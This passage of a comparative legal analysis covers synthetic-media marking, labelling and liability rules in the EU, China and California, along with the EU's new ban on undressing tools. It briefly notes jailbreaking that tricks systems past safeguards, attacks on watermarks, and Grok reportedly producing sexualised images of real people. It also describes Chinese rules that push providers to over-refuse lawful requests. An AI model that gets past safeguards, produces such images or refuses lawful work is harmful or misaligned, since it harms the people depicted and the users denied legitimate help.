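National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules, enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office enforces the marking duty instead where one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Office would normally supervise OpenAI's image tool, for example, while a national authority would supervise a small app built on another company's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including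 a candidate shown in an unlabelled deepfake, can complain, but Article 50 gives that candidate no right to compensation.

The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover for large companies, but the lower of the two for small and medium-sized ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000. If marking and detection cost it €100,000 a year, a single fine would be cheaper than complying. But regulators can fine it again or restrict the sale of its tool under EU product law, and a sales restriction is probably the more serious threat to a company with one product.

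### Strong reasons to mark, weak reasons to refuse

For a provider that signs the Code, the safeguards fall into quite distinct groups.

| Safeguard | Status under Article 50 and the Code |
|---|---|
| Signed metadata and watermark | Required of the provider, with narrow exceptions |
| Free detection tool | Required of the provider |
| Detectors that work together | Required of the provider by 2 February 2027 |
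| Button for adding a visible label | Encouraged |
| Marks built into the model by its developer | Encouraged |
| Records of outputs | Optional, and not sufficient by themselves |
| Records of prompts | Not required |
| Refusing requests or blocking real people's likenesses | Not covered |

A large provider has a strong reason to build everything in the first three rows. The duty applies to every file, even harmless ones, so the provider can't avoid it by attracting only respectable customers. The detector requirement matters as much as the mark, because without it a provider could comply with a watermark that only its own staff could read.

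Article 50, like California's daily fine for missing marks, gives the same company no reason to refuse the prompt for the fake withdrawal video. A company that marks the clip properly has not breached the article, even if the clip causes serious harm. If the mark is missing, regulators consider the consequences of the breach when setting the fine, so that harm could increase it.

Article 50 also does little to help find the person who typed the prompt. The Code says its optional logging measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts, and the Commission's guidelines say marks should not involve processing information about who created the content. This protects whistleblowers and ordinary users. It also means the mark on the withdrawal clip would identify company B's tool at most, and the candidate would need some other law to get the user's name.

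Model developers have only a commercial reason to build marking tools. Suppose ten apps run on company A's model and each would spend €100,000 on its own marks and detector, while A could build one set for all of them for €400,000. The shared set would save €600,000 in total, so A could charge a price that benefits everybody. A developer that gives its weights away has no such customers, and by publishing only the model it avoids the duty it would have if it offered an app. Article 50 therefore makes releasing a bare model slightly cheaper than running a tool, which is a poor incentive if the aim is to get more synthetic media marked.

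### The burden on honest users

The organisations most likely to label their deepfakes are the least likely to deceive anyone with them. A museum that publishes a realistic video of a historical figure speaking may have to add an icon, while somebody who fakes a candidate's withdrawal will ignore the rule or may be exempt from it as a private person. The label can also reduce readers' trust in honest users, such as a charity that uses AI to illustrate a real famine. This will happen if labels reduce belief in accurate images, as they did with misleading ones in the experiments that Langehennig described.

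Supporters of the rule reply that people are entitled to the information even when nobody means to deceive them. In the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. The Code describes a label as information about where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy, but viewers may not make that distinction.

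The better reply is that paragraph 2 doesn't rely on anyone's honesty, because the tool marks a liar's file and a museum's file alike. The museum's visitors don't notice the mark. The provider bears most of the cost and can spread it over all its users. The exceptions for minor edits, reviewed text and evident satire remove much of the labelling burden.

This is a much stronger defence of the marks than of the labels. If mainly honest organisations use the icon, viewers may come to assume that videos without it are real, which would make the fake withdrawal more believable. A platform could prevent this by reading the marks on upload and labelling every synthetic clip itself, but Article 50 doesn't require it to.

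## China: duties on every link, with the service provider in front

Chinese law requires platforms to check uploads for marks that identify synthetic media, and it gives duties to almost everyone else who handles such media. The company that offers the generating tool has by far the most. Three sets of rules assign these duties. The central government's deep synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) followed that August, and measures on labelling took effect in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads enforcement of all three.

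None of the three uses a concept like "deepfake". The 2022 provisions define deep synthesis by technique, as the use of generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. This covers chatbot answers, computer-written music and the restoration of old photographs, whether or not a real person appears in them.

### What the provider must do

Article 7 gives the provider "primary responsibility for information security" and requires it to run systems for registering users, reviewing its algorithms, checking what people publish and preventing fraud. The next few articles set out specific tasks under this responsibility.

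When someone signs up for a video app, Article 9 requires the provider to check their identity through a phone number, an identity card, a company registration code or the state's online identity service. Users who haven't passed the check can't publish anything through the app. Article 10 requires the provider to review each user's prompts and the resulting videos, using software or staff. The provider must also build a library of features for recognising "illegal and negative" content, which covers more than what the law bans. When the provider finds such content, it must act on it, keep records and report it to the authorities.

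Under Article 11, a provider that discovers someone has used its service to spread false information must promptly "dispel the rumors" and report the matter. No US or EU rule on synthetic media puts a similar duty on the maker of a tool. Company B would have to tell the public that the withdrawal video was false, though in practice a provider would often need officials to tell it so.

Article 16 requires service providers to mark everything their services produce, without interfering with its use. Article 17 also requires a visible label where the output could confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that significantly alters content. For other tools, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. China makes the provider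 responsible for applying the visible label, while the EU makes the deployer responsible.

Article 14 places only a light duty on services that edit real people's faces or voices. They must prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent, but the article does not require them to check that users did so. A tick box would probably be enough.

### Technical supporters, app stores and users

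Company A, which trained the model behind company B's app, is a technical supporter under Chinese law. It must protect its training data, follow privacy rules where the data contain personal information, and regularly review its algorithms. Both companies must prompt users about consent.

Article 15 requires a security assessment of tools that can generate or edit faces and voices, or objects and scenes that might affect national security or the nation's image. One English translation refers to tools with certain "functional models or frameworks". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), another translation, refers to "models, templates and other tools", which more clearly covers a company that supplies only a model. Technical supporters must also file details with the regulator if the service could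 influence public opinion or mobilise people, and must suspend services on request if the authorities find a serious security risk.

The provisions do not require A to verify users, read prompts or mark the output. A is responsible for what the model can do, and B for what people do with it, which fits what each knows.

App stores must check that a deep synthesis app has completed its assessment and filing before listing it, and must remove apps that break the rules. They are strong gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, because a small developer has few other ways to reach phone users. They have no control over websites, or over model weights that people download directly.

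Users must not make or spread prohibited content or "fake news information" with these services. The provisions don't require intent and have no exemption for personal use like the one in the EU's AI Act.

### The provider answers as the producer

Besides assigning tasks, the 2023 measures make providers bear "responsibility as the producers of online information content" (Article 9), even though users supply the ideas. Section 230 takes nearly the opposite approach, at least for posts that a user wrote without the service's help.

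Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and then report to the authorities. An American company whose tool produced an illegal video might close the user's account without trying to keep the model from doing it again.

The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that tools made for businesses may also fall outside the rules. The rules are less clear for a company that sells access to its model through a programming interface. Article 22 counts such a company as a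 provider, so if A sells access to B and B runs a public app, both could be answerable for the same video. The measures don't explain how they would share responsibility.

Before the text became final, the drafters dropped a specific requirement for users to register under their real names and another that held providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data's sources (Library of Congress, 2023). Dropping the registration requirement probably mattered little, because the 2022 provisions cover text generation as well as video and their identity check remains in force. The final version still requires providers to use data and foundation models "that have lawful sources".

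### Marks, labels and three degrees of certainty

The CAC and three other agencies announced the labelling measures on 14 March 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The measures took effect on 1 September, along with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard that contains the technical details.

Under the Chinese central government's measures, a visible or audible label is "explicit" and a mark in the file's data is "implicit". A video needs a visible notice on its opening screen or around the player. An audio clip needs a spoken notice or a recognisable sound pattern, and a text needs a notice at its beginning, middle or end. If the service lets users download or export their work, the file must contain the explicit label.

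The implicit label goes in the metadata and must state that the content is synthetic, give the provider's name or code, and include a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but, unlike the EU's Code of Practice, don't require them. They also don't require a public detector or cryptographic signature, so anyone who can edit metadata could add a false implicit label to genuine footage. Article 10 bans maliciously fabricating labels, but a platform following the rules would still tell viewers that such footage was synthetic.

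China relies on platforms where the EU relies on detectors. Article 6 tells a platform what to do with each upload.

| What the platform finds | What its label must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is synthetic |
| No implicit label, but the uploader declares the content synthetic | The content may be synthetic |
| Neither, but an explicit label or other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected of being synthetic |

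In all three cases the platform must also write its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata. This partly makes up for the loss of an earlier label. For example, if a fake reaches one platform as a screen recording with no metadata and the uploader admits that AI made it, the platform labels the clip and adds a new implicit label. A second platform that receives a copy of that file can then read the new label.

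The last row depends on detectors, which often raise false alarms. The word "suspected" reflects that uncertainty, but it may be little help to a person whose footage of a real event is labelled. The measures forbid harming others through improper labelling, but they don't set up a way to contest a label.

Uploaders must declare synthetic content and use the platform's labelling function. App stores have to ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and, if so, check their labelling materials. Article 10 also bans offering tools or services that help others maliciously remove or forge labels.

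### Copies without a visible label

Article 9 of the measures allows a provider to supply a file without an explicit label if the user asks, as a film studio might to avoid a notice in every shot. The provider must first make clear in the service agreement that the user is responsible for labeling the file and for how they use it. It must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata should still identify the file as synthetic. It isn't limited to studios, so someone planning to fake a candidate's withdrawal could request a copy without the visible label on the same terms, but would also have to strip the metadata, which the measures forbid.

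The provider's log protects the public here, because it records the request and, under the 2022 provisions, the provider has already checked who made it. This deters someone who expects an investigation much more than someone using a stolen phone number. The protection also weakens with time, because a provider may delete the logs after six months.

### Penalties and campaigns

All three sets of rules leave fines to other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, whose penalties rose on 1 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) sets out the new amounts. A company that fails to stop, delete or report illegal content faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000). The maximum rises to 2 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious, and to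 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are particularly serious. The law doesn't define "serious" or "particularly serious" for these breaches. At the two higher levels, the authorities can also suspend or close the business and fine the staff directly responsible up to 1 million yuan each.

Where no other law sets a penalty, a missing label may bring only a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem under the 2023 measures. The next step is suspension, if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Latham & Watkins add that regulators can waive a fine for a minor, harmless breach that the company corrected promptly.

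The best-known labelling case followed this pattern. In April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying (CapCut outside China), the character app Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC did not detail the penalties in its statement. The labelling rules had been in force for almost eight months, and ByteDance is one of the companies best able to follow them.

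Most enforcement happens in campaigns lasting several months, in which the CAC sets targets for local offices and platforms. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) covers one in February. A larger campaign against the misuse of AI began in April. 王's *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) reports the results of its first phase, which dealt with unregistered models, weak filters and poisoned training data as well as labels. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the results of the second phase, which dealt with false information, impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors. 崔's *短视频内容标注不规范？* (2026) covers a separate drive to label short videos, which also applied to staged scenes with human actors.

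| Campaign | Official figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | 13,421 accounts penalised, more than 543,000 items removed | TechNode |
| AI misuse, first phase, to July | More than 14,000 AI products and 6 million items removed, 26,000 accounts blocked | 王 |
| Short-video labels, May to July | 241,000 videos removed, 21,000 accounts penalised, 1.275 million labels corrected or added | 崔 |
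| AI misuse, second phase, to September | 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps penalised | Xinhua |

These numbers come from the regulator and measure enforcement effort, not how many fakes the platforms missed or how much of the removed content would have deceived anyone. Still, neither the US states nor the EU has come close to acting against toolmakers on the scale of China's removal of 14,000 AI products.

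### What courts have ordered toolmakers to pay

Chinese courts have held several operators of generative AI tools liable, usually for small sums. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that generated pictures resembling Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The site used another company's model through a programming interface and argued that it had outsourced the work. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) describes how the court rejected that argument and ordered the site to block such images, for instance by filtering keywords. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data because the site hadn't trained the model. The plaintiff had not sued the model's developer. The court treated conspicuous labels, warnings to users and a complaints channel as part of a provider's duty of care.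 It awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 claimed.

Courts have also ruled against face-swapping apps. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), the Beijing Internet Court ruled in June 2024 that an app had infringed the personal information rights of people whose videos it turned into face-swap templates, even though a contractor did the swapping. China Daily puts the payment to two women at 3,500 yuan, or $482. In a Chongqing case summarised by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the court held that removing such an app from the market doesn't necessarily free its operator from liability. Both operators had supplied other people's likenesses to their users, so these cases were easier to decide than one in which a user uploads someone else's photograph.

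Two cases come closer to that situation. In December 2024 a Hangzhou appeal court ruled on a platform where users could upload pictures of Ultraman, train a small add-on model on them and generate more. The platform pointed to its copyright terms and takedown procedure, but the court found that it had not done enough to prevent infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan. According to CMS's summary, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, the court favoured leniency about training and strictness about output. In November 2025 a Shanghai court cleared another AI platform that had a complaints mechanism and similar terms. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to what each platform knew, as the Hangzhou court found that the platform should have known what its users were training.

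Outside copyright and likeness cases, a user who sues over bad output has to prove fault. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user after a chatbot invented a university campus. The news site Sixth Tone reports that the court classed AI output as a service, not a product, so the user had to show that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that the judgment is final. The court's approach is close to the negligence rule in the earlier example.

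Platforms can recover money from toolmakers too. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a Hangzhou court ordered two generative AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan because they had used AI to mass-produce fake endorsements on it. The claim was for unfair competition, so it needed no contract between the platform and the toolmakers. Such a claim may not succeed against the provider of a general-purpose tool whose customer posts one fake.

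Users are also liable. In March 2026 a Beijing court ordered a user who had posted AI videos about a dead livestreaming host to apologise and pay the host's agency, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). The user had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources, and the court held that people must check AI-generated content before publishing it.

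Criminal courts have imposed far harsher penalties. A Shanghai court sentenced the developer and the operator of AlienChat, a companion chatbot built on an overseas model, to four years and 18 months in prison respectively for profiting from obscene content (China Daily). The content was produced in conversations between the chatbot and paying customers. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the appeal court adjourned in January to await expert opinions on the technology.

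### What a provider has reason to build

A Chinese provider must review the videos its service generates and answer for their content, so properly marking a harmful video isn't enough. Unlike Article 50, Chinese law therefore gives providers a reason to build systems that refuse harmful requests as well as mark their output. Because providers must inspect prompts, they also can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to look, as they could under laws that make liability depend on knowledge.

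The fines alone would not justify much spending on safeguards. About 14 fines at the top of the lowest band would equal the cost of the hypothetical $1 million filter. Suspension is a bigger threat. An app with annual revenue of $24 million loses $2 million for each month offline, so preventing one month's suspension would cover the filter's cost twice. Managers also risk their own money and, as the AlienChat case showed, their liberty. Unlike claims for damages, these penalties don't lose force when a company has few assets.

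China's rules give companies a weaker incentive to mark output than California's, where a penalty of $5,000 a day accumulates from the first day. If Chinese regulators usually respond to a missing label by ordering the company to add it, the company can save money by waiting for the order. And since metadata satisfies the Chinese measures, a provider has little legal reason to spend money on a watermark that survives a screenshot.

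Companies have described the changes they made during the 2026 campaign, but they were reporting to their regulator and had an incentive to appear diligent. Alibaba improved its matching of digital fingerprints and its keyword blocking. Douyin, Weibo and other platforms expanded their databases of faces, cloned voices and known violations. The companies behind Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots tightened their review of both training material and output. The tighter review of training material is rare evidence of a rule about content affecting a model before anyone uses it.

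Providers probably put their strongest safeguards where the penalties are heaviest, and the heaviest penalties protect the state's priorities. A person whose face is used in a fake can expect a court to award a few thousand yuan, so a provider weighing the two risks will take more care over a video that embarrasses an official than over one that embarrasses a shop assistant. Regulators do also act against impersonation, and in the second phase of the campaign they punished accounts that used swapped faces and voices to imitate public figures.

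### The cost to speech and anonymity

The same filters that stop fraud also enforce political limits. The 2022 provisions require services to follow "the correct political direction" and ban output that harms "the image of the nation". The 2023 measures require them to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". None of the three sets of rules exempts satire. Providers face penalties for letting banned material through but not for refusing lawful requests, so they have good reason to refuse anything doubtful. The 2022 provisions require a channel for users' appeals, but this is a modest safeguard because the company that refused the request also decides the appeal.

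Some of the published cases had little to do with deception. The first example in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), the regulator's notice as republished by the newspaper 每日经济新闻, concerns accounts that used AI to rework the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* with altered characters and lurid plots. Hardly any viewers would have mistaken these for records of real events.

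Police have also used the rules on rumours to protect companies. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases, several of which involved AI. Two men made fake videos of car crashes, which a manufacturer could complain about in most legal systems. A third claimed that a carmaker's genuine video of a drifting manoeuvre was AI-generated, and that a self-driving vehicle had hit a street cleaner. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. If wrongly calling a video fake can lead to police action, people may hesitate to question a company's footage, even when they are right.

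The identity check also has a drawback, which is that it makes users easier to trace. The implicit label carries a provider code and a reference number, the provider keeps logs, and the account belongs to a verified person, so an investigator could trace a file to its maker. Li Ya, a lawyer quoted by China Daily on the March ruling, sees labelling as a key step towards a "full accountability chain". This gives the victim of a malicious fake a great advantage over Colorado, where the candidate might have no one to sue. However, the Chinese rules require providers to help regulators and give the victim no right to see the logs.

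The same chain would expose a factory worker who used an AI voice to hide their own in a video about a safety failure. The EU's guidelines avoid this by keeping information about the creator out of the mark. China's 2023 measures forbid providers from illegally keeping or handing over identifying records, but that offers little protection when the law itself requires the records and gives the authorities access to them.

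### Open-weight developers

Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish open-weight models and also run public chatbots. They have every duty of a provider for the chatbots, but probably not for the published weights. The 2023 measures apply to services for the mainland public and exempt organisations that only develop the technology, and uploading weights does not look like running a service.

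The 2022 provisions are less clear. Article 15 requires a security assessment from technical supporters who supply models that can generate faces or voices, and a developer whose free model is used in a public app could fit that description. But the drafters seem to have had in mind suppliers with known customers, and a developer cannot suspend service to someone who has already downloaded its model.

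Regulators have started paying attention to open-source material. The first phase of the 2026 campaign removed nine open-source datasets. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a government safety framework published in September covers vulnerabilities in open-source models. Neither step requires developers to build marks into a model's weights.

Anyone who builds a public app on those weights becomes a provider with all the duties described above, and the Guangzhou ruling suggests that blaming the model's developer won't work as a defence. App builders therefore have a reason to choose models that already refuse banned requests, which gives developers who want Chinese customers a reason to train those refusals in. A developer that releases the same model it uses in its own chatbot has probably done much of this training already. The refusals remain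 in the released weights until someone trains them out, but the identity check, prompt review, logs and metadata are part of the hosted service and aren't released with the model.

A fake made at home with a downloaded model therefore normally reaches the platform unmarked. If the uploader doesn't declare it, the platform can rely only on its detectors to identify it.

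## California's AI Transparency Act and bans on undressing tools: duties on the maker of the tool

China regulates nearly everyone who handles synthetic media, while California's AI Transparency Act and the bans on undressing tools start with the company that makes the tool. The California Act requires that company to mark the tool's output, whatever the output shows. The bans make certain output unlawful, so the company has to stop the tool from producing it.

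### Who has to mark, and what the mark must contain

California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, originally covered only generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the act's start by seven months to 2 August 2026. SB 1000 rewrote it on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect.

SB 1000 removed the user threshold. The Act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that the public in California can use, so a student who puts a free face-swapping site online has the same marking duty as OpenAI. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for entertainment companies. The exemption used to cover television, streaming and films, but now covers only video games without user-generated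 content.

Assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for someone who has lost their speech, is exempt until 2029. Disability Rights California argued that marking such speech as synthetic would misdescribe a person's own words and might disclose their disability. A provider that falsely claims to offer assistive technology owes $50,000 a day.

The mark applies to images, video and audio, but not to text. It must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider can instead link to a permanent web page with these details, which suits a watermark that can hold only a number. The mark must follow recognised industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". All of these requirements apply only as far as technically feasible.

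Cropping, resizing, sharpening and colour changes count as "minor modifications" and need no mark. This makes a trivial edit less likely to leave a genuine photograph with an AI mark, but doesn't rule it out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators, warns of the trick Young and colleagues described, in which someone runs genuine footage through a generator to get it marked. The Act neither requires nor forbids a mark on such a file.

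SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 1000 and the original law, argued that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for a consumer to learn where content came from. This objection was strongest in the short term, because platforms don't have to display marks until January 2027. In the November 2026 election, the Act therefore required nothing that a voter would see without checking a file.

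To allow such checks, each provider must offer a free public tool that accepts an upload or a link and reports whether the provider's own system made or altered the content. Other software must be able to use the tool, so a newsroom could query several providers' tools at once. SB 1000 lets a provider direct users to another party's compliant tool, which should help the small companies that the bill brought under the Act. Providers can also restrict access to prevent malicious use, such as trial-and-error attacks on watermarks.

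The Act treats anonymity in almost the opposite way to the Chinese rules, which require an identity check before anyone can publish through a generating service. A Californian provider can't require personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply" with the Act for access to its system. Read literally, this would stop a video app from requiring an email address, since nobody needs one to mark a file. A court might read the clause less strictly, because paid services have to bill their customers. Either way, the Act does little to help a candidate find out who typed the prompt for the fake withdrawal, and the verification tool can't reveal personal information without that person's consent.

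### A hundred days without a mark

A company with 50,000 users came under the Act on the day SB 1000 took effect, with no grace period. If it took 100 days to start marking its videos, through 7 January 2027, it would owe $500,000 at $5,000 a day, plus the government's legal fees if it lost in court. If it also had no verification tool, a court would have to decide whether each day counted as one violation or two, because the Act sets the penalty per violation but also treats each day as a separate violation. Two violations a day would double the penalty to $1 million.

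The amount does not depend on how many files the company left unmarked or on its size. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $500,000 in about 26 minutes. Under the EU's 3% maximum, it could owe $300 million. A hobbyist with $30,000 in savings would owe all of it after six days, and the following 94 days of fines would not deter them further. The fine therefore works best on companies between these two sizes.

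### Licensees who switch the marks off

A company that licenses a model from another company may be able to disable the marks. SB 1000 replaced the original rule for this situation.

| | SB 942 (2024) | SB 1000 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When A grants the licence | The contract must require B to keep the marks working | A must tell B about its duties under the Act |
| When A learns that B has disabled the marks | A must revoke the licence within 96 hours | A must end the licence or notify B within 72 hours |
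| What B must do | Stop using the system once A revokes the licence | Repair or stop using the system within 96 hours of the notice, and tell A which it did |
| If B does not comply | The state can ask a court for an order and legal fees | A must report B to the Attorney General |
| Whether A must look for violations | Not addressed | No |

Suppose A learns at noon on a Monday that B's app no longer marks its videos. Under the old rule, A had until noon on Friday to revoke the licence. Under the new one, A could wait until noon on Thursday to send the notice, and B would then have until noon on the following Monday to repair the system or stop. The app could run without marks for seven days after the discovery instead of four. The new rule lets a licensee that made an honest mistake keep its business. The Act sets no deadline for A's report to the Attorney General.

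According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the change was meant to fit common licensing practices. An open-source licence usually grants the same permission to everyone who downloads a model, so there may be no particular customer to cut off. SB 1000 limits A's duty to "identifiable" licensees. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, had complained that the bill made developers police their customers. It also wanted an exemption for business customers, but the final text has none.

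Licensees now have duties, but the penalty for ignoring them may be small. Each day counts as a separate violation for covered providers, large platforms and device makers, but that rule doesn't mention licensees. B might therefore owe a single $5,000 penalty, unless a court found that B had "otherwise produced" the altered system and was itself a covered provider. That argument would be plausible if B had retrained the model, but weaker if it had only switched off a setting. It is also unclear whether A's duty arises if B strips the marks from videos it takes from A's service, since B hasn't modified the system.

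The developer's duty depends on what it knows, which gives it a financial reason not to look for violations. Suppose a customer pays the developer $20,000 a month. If the developer knows about the violation and does nothing, it owes $150,000 for every 30 days, so it will act. If it never finds out, it owes nothing and keeps the $20,000.

A could monitor B's app without reading customers' data, though one defence of the rule is that monitoring would require it. Because the app is open to the public, A could make one clip a month with it and run the clip through the verification tool that A already has to provide, at almost no cost.

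A can't avoid all knowledge, however, because the Act requires providers to collect feedback on their verification tools. If a user reported that the tool found no mark on a clip from B's app, which runs on A's model, A would know enough to have to act. A researcher or one of B's competitors could send such a report deliberately, but they would have to know whose model the app uses, and the mark that would have told them is missing. The Hangzhou court's approach, which held a platform responsible for what it should have known, would remove most of A's incentive not to look, though A would then have to guess how much checking was enough.

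### Platforms, hosting sites and cameras

AB 853 extends the Act beyond providers. The Assembly committee describes California's plan as labelling generated content as fake and much genuine content as real, and displaying both labels prominently online.

From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must check the content they distribute for marks that follow widely adopted standards. The platforms covered include search engines, file-sharing services, and messaging services that let people reach more than 100 users at once. They must tell users whether a mark is available, name the tool or camera that made the content, and let users inspect the details. As far as technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly stripping marks. Under the original Act, a provider could have used a mark that platforms didn't have to read. SB 1000 closed this gap by requiring providers'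 marks to work with industry standards.

If a file has no mark, a platform has no further duty under California's law. Chinese platforms must also ask uploaders whether they used AI and look for other traces of it. Platforms following California's approach won't wrongly label a genuine clip as "suspected" of being synthetic, but a fake without its mark will look like any other post.

From the same date, a site that offers model weights or source code for download must not knowingly make available a system that fails to place the required marks. The EU's Article 50 has no comparable duty for such sites, and China's covers app stores instead. Many people get open-weight models from a few sites, so the California duty could reach much of their distribution. However, model weights are a file of numbers, and separate software often adds the mark. The Act also doesn't require sites to test models,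 so a site could say it didn't know whether a model's output had marks. The daily penalty rule doesn't mention hosting sites, so a site that knowingly offered such a model for 100 days might owe $5,000, whereas a provider would owe $500,000 for the same period.

The Act covers makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders for devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028. These devices must by default add the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time of recording, as far as technically feasible. Users must be able to choose whether to include this information. A candidate could use such a mark to show that a recording was genuine, though recordings from older phones will lack one.

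### The EU's ban on undressing tools

None of the duties above stops a tool from making a fake. The EU has gone further for one kind of fake by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Commission's original proposal contained no such ban. The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, Parliament refused to compromise on the issue after the Grok scandal.

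The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Only the depiction of the person has to be realistic, so the ban still applies if the background is fantasy. Cartoons fall outside it. Changing the contrast of an existing nude photograph is also lawful, because it doesn't expose more of the body.

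The ban covering images of adults leaves out some of the images that caused the Grok scandal. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that Grok showed real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise partly undressed. A realistic picture of an adult in a bikini falls outside the ban if it reveals no intimate parts, which include exposed buttocks. Other laws may still protect the person shown.

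A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make such material, as with an app that advertises that it undresses women. The second is when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the provider either lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it or fails to correct misuse that people observe or report. The second test keeps an operator from avoiding the rule simply by calling the same software a photo editor.

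One strange image from one strange prompt would not be reproducible. The sexualised images that Grok reportedly produced by the million surely would be.

The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The standard therefore rises as other companies' safeguards improve. As under the negligence rule in the earlier example, a provider that takes reasonable precautions doesn't break the ban just because a user gets past them.

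A service can still make explicit images of consenting adults, but it must be able to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Having the uploader tick a box would probably satisfy China's rule on face editing, but it seems unlikely to be enough here.

Users break the ban only if they are deployers and use a system for the purpose of making such material. A schoolboy who uses a tool to undress a classmate in a photograph for his own purposes is probably not a deployer, because the AI Act doesn't treat purely personal use as deployment. He may face criminal punishment, but the AI Act mainly affects whoever supplied the tool.

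Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for missing marks. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so an undressing site with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. An order to take the tool off the market would probably hurt the site more. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office has sole authority over AI systems built into the largest platforms. The office would therefore handle a case about Grok on X.

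The Commission is still working out how to apply the ban. Its draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Objections to the ban

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights and human rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but argues that the ban could encourage companies to filter too much. The groups mention consensual adult content, sex workers, sexual health information and security testing. They also say a company shouldn't be liable merely because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system (trick it into bypassing its safeguards).

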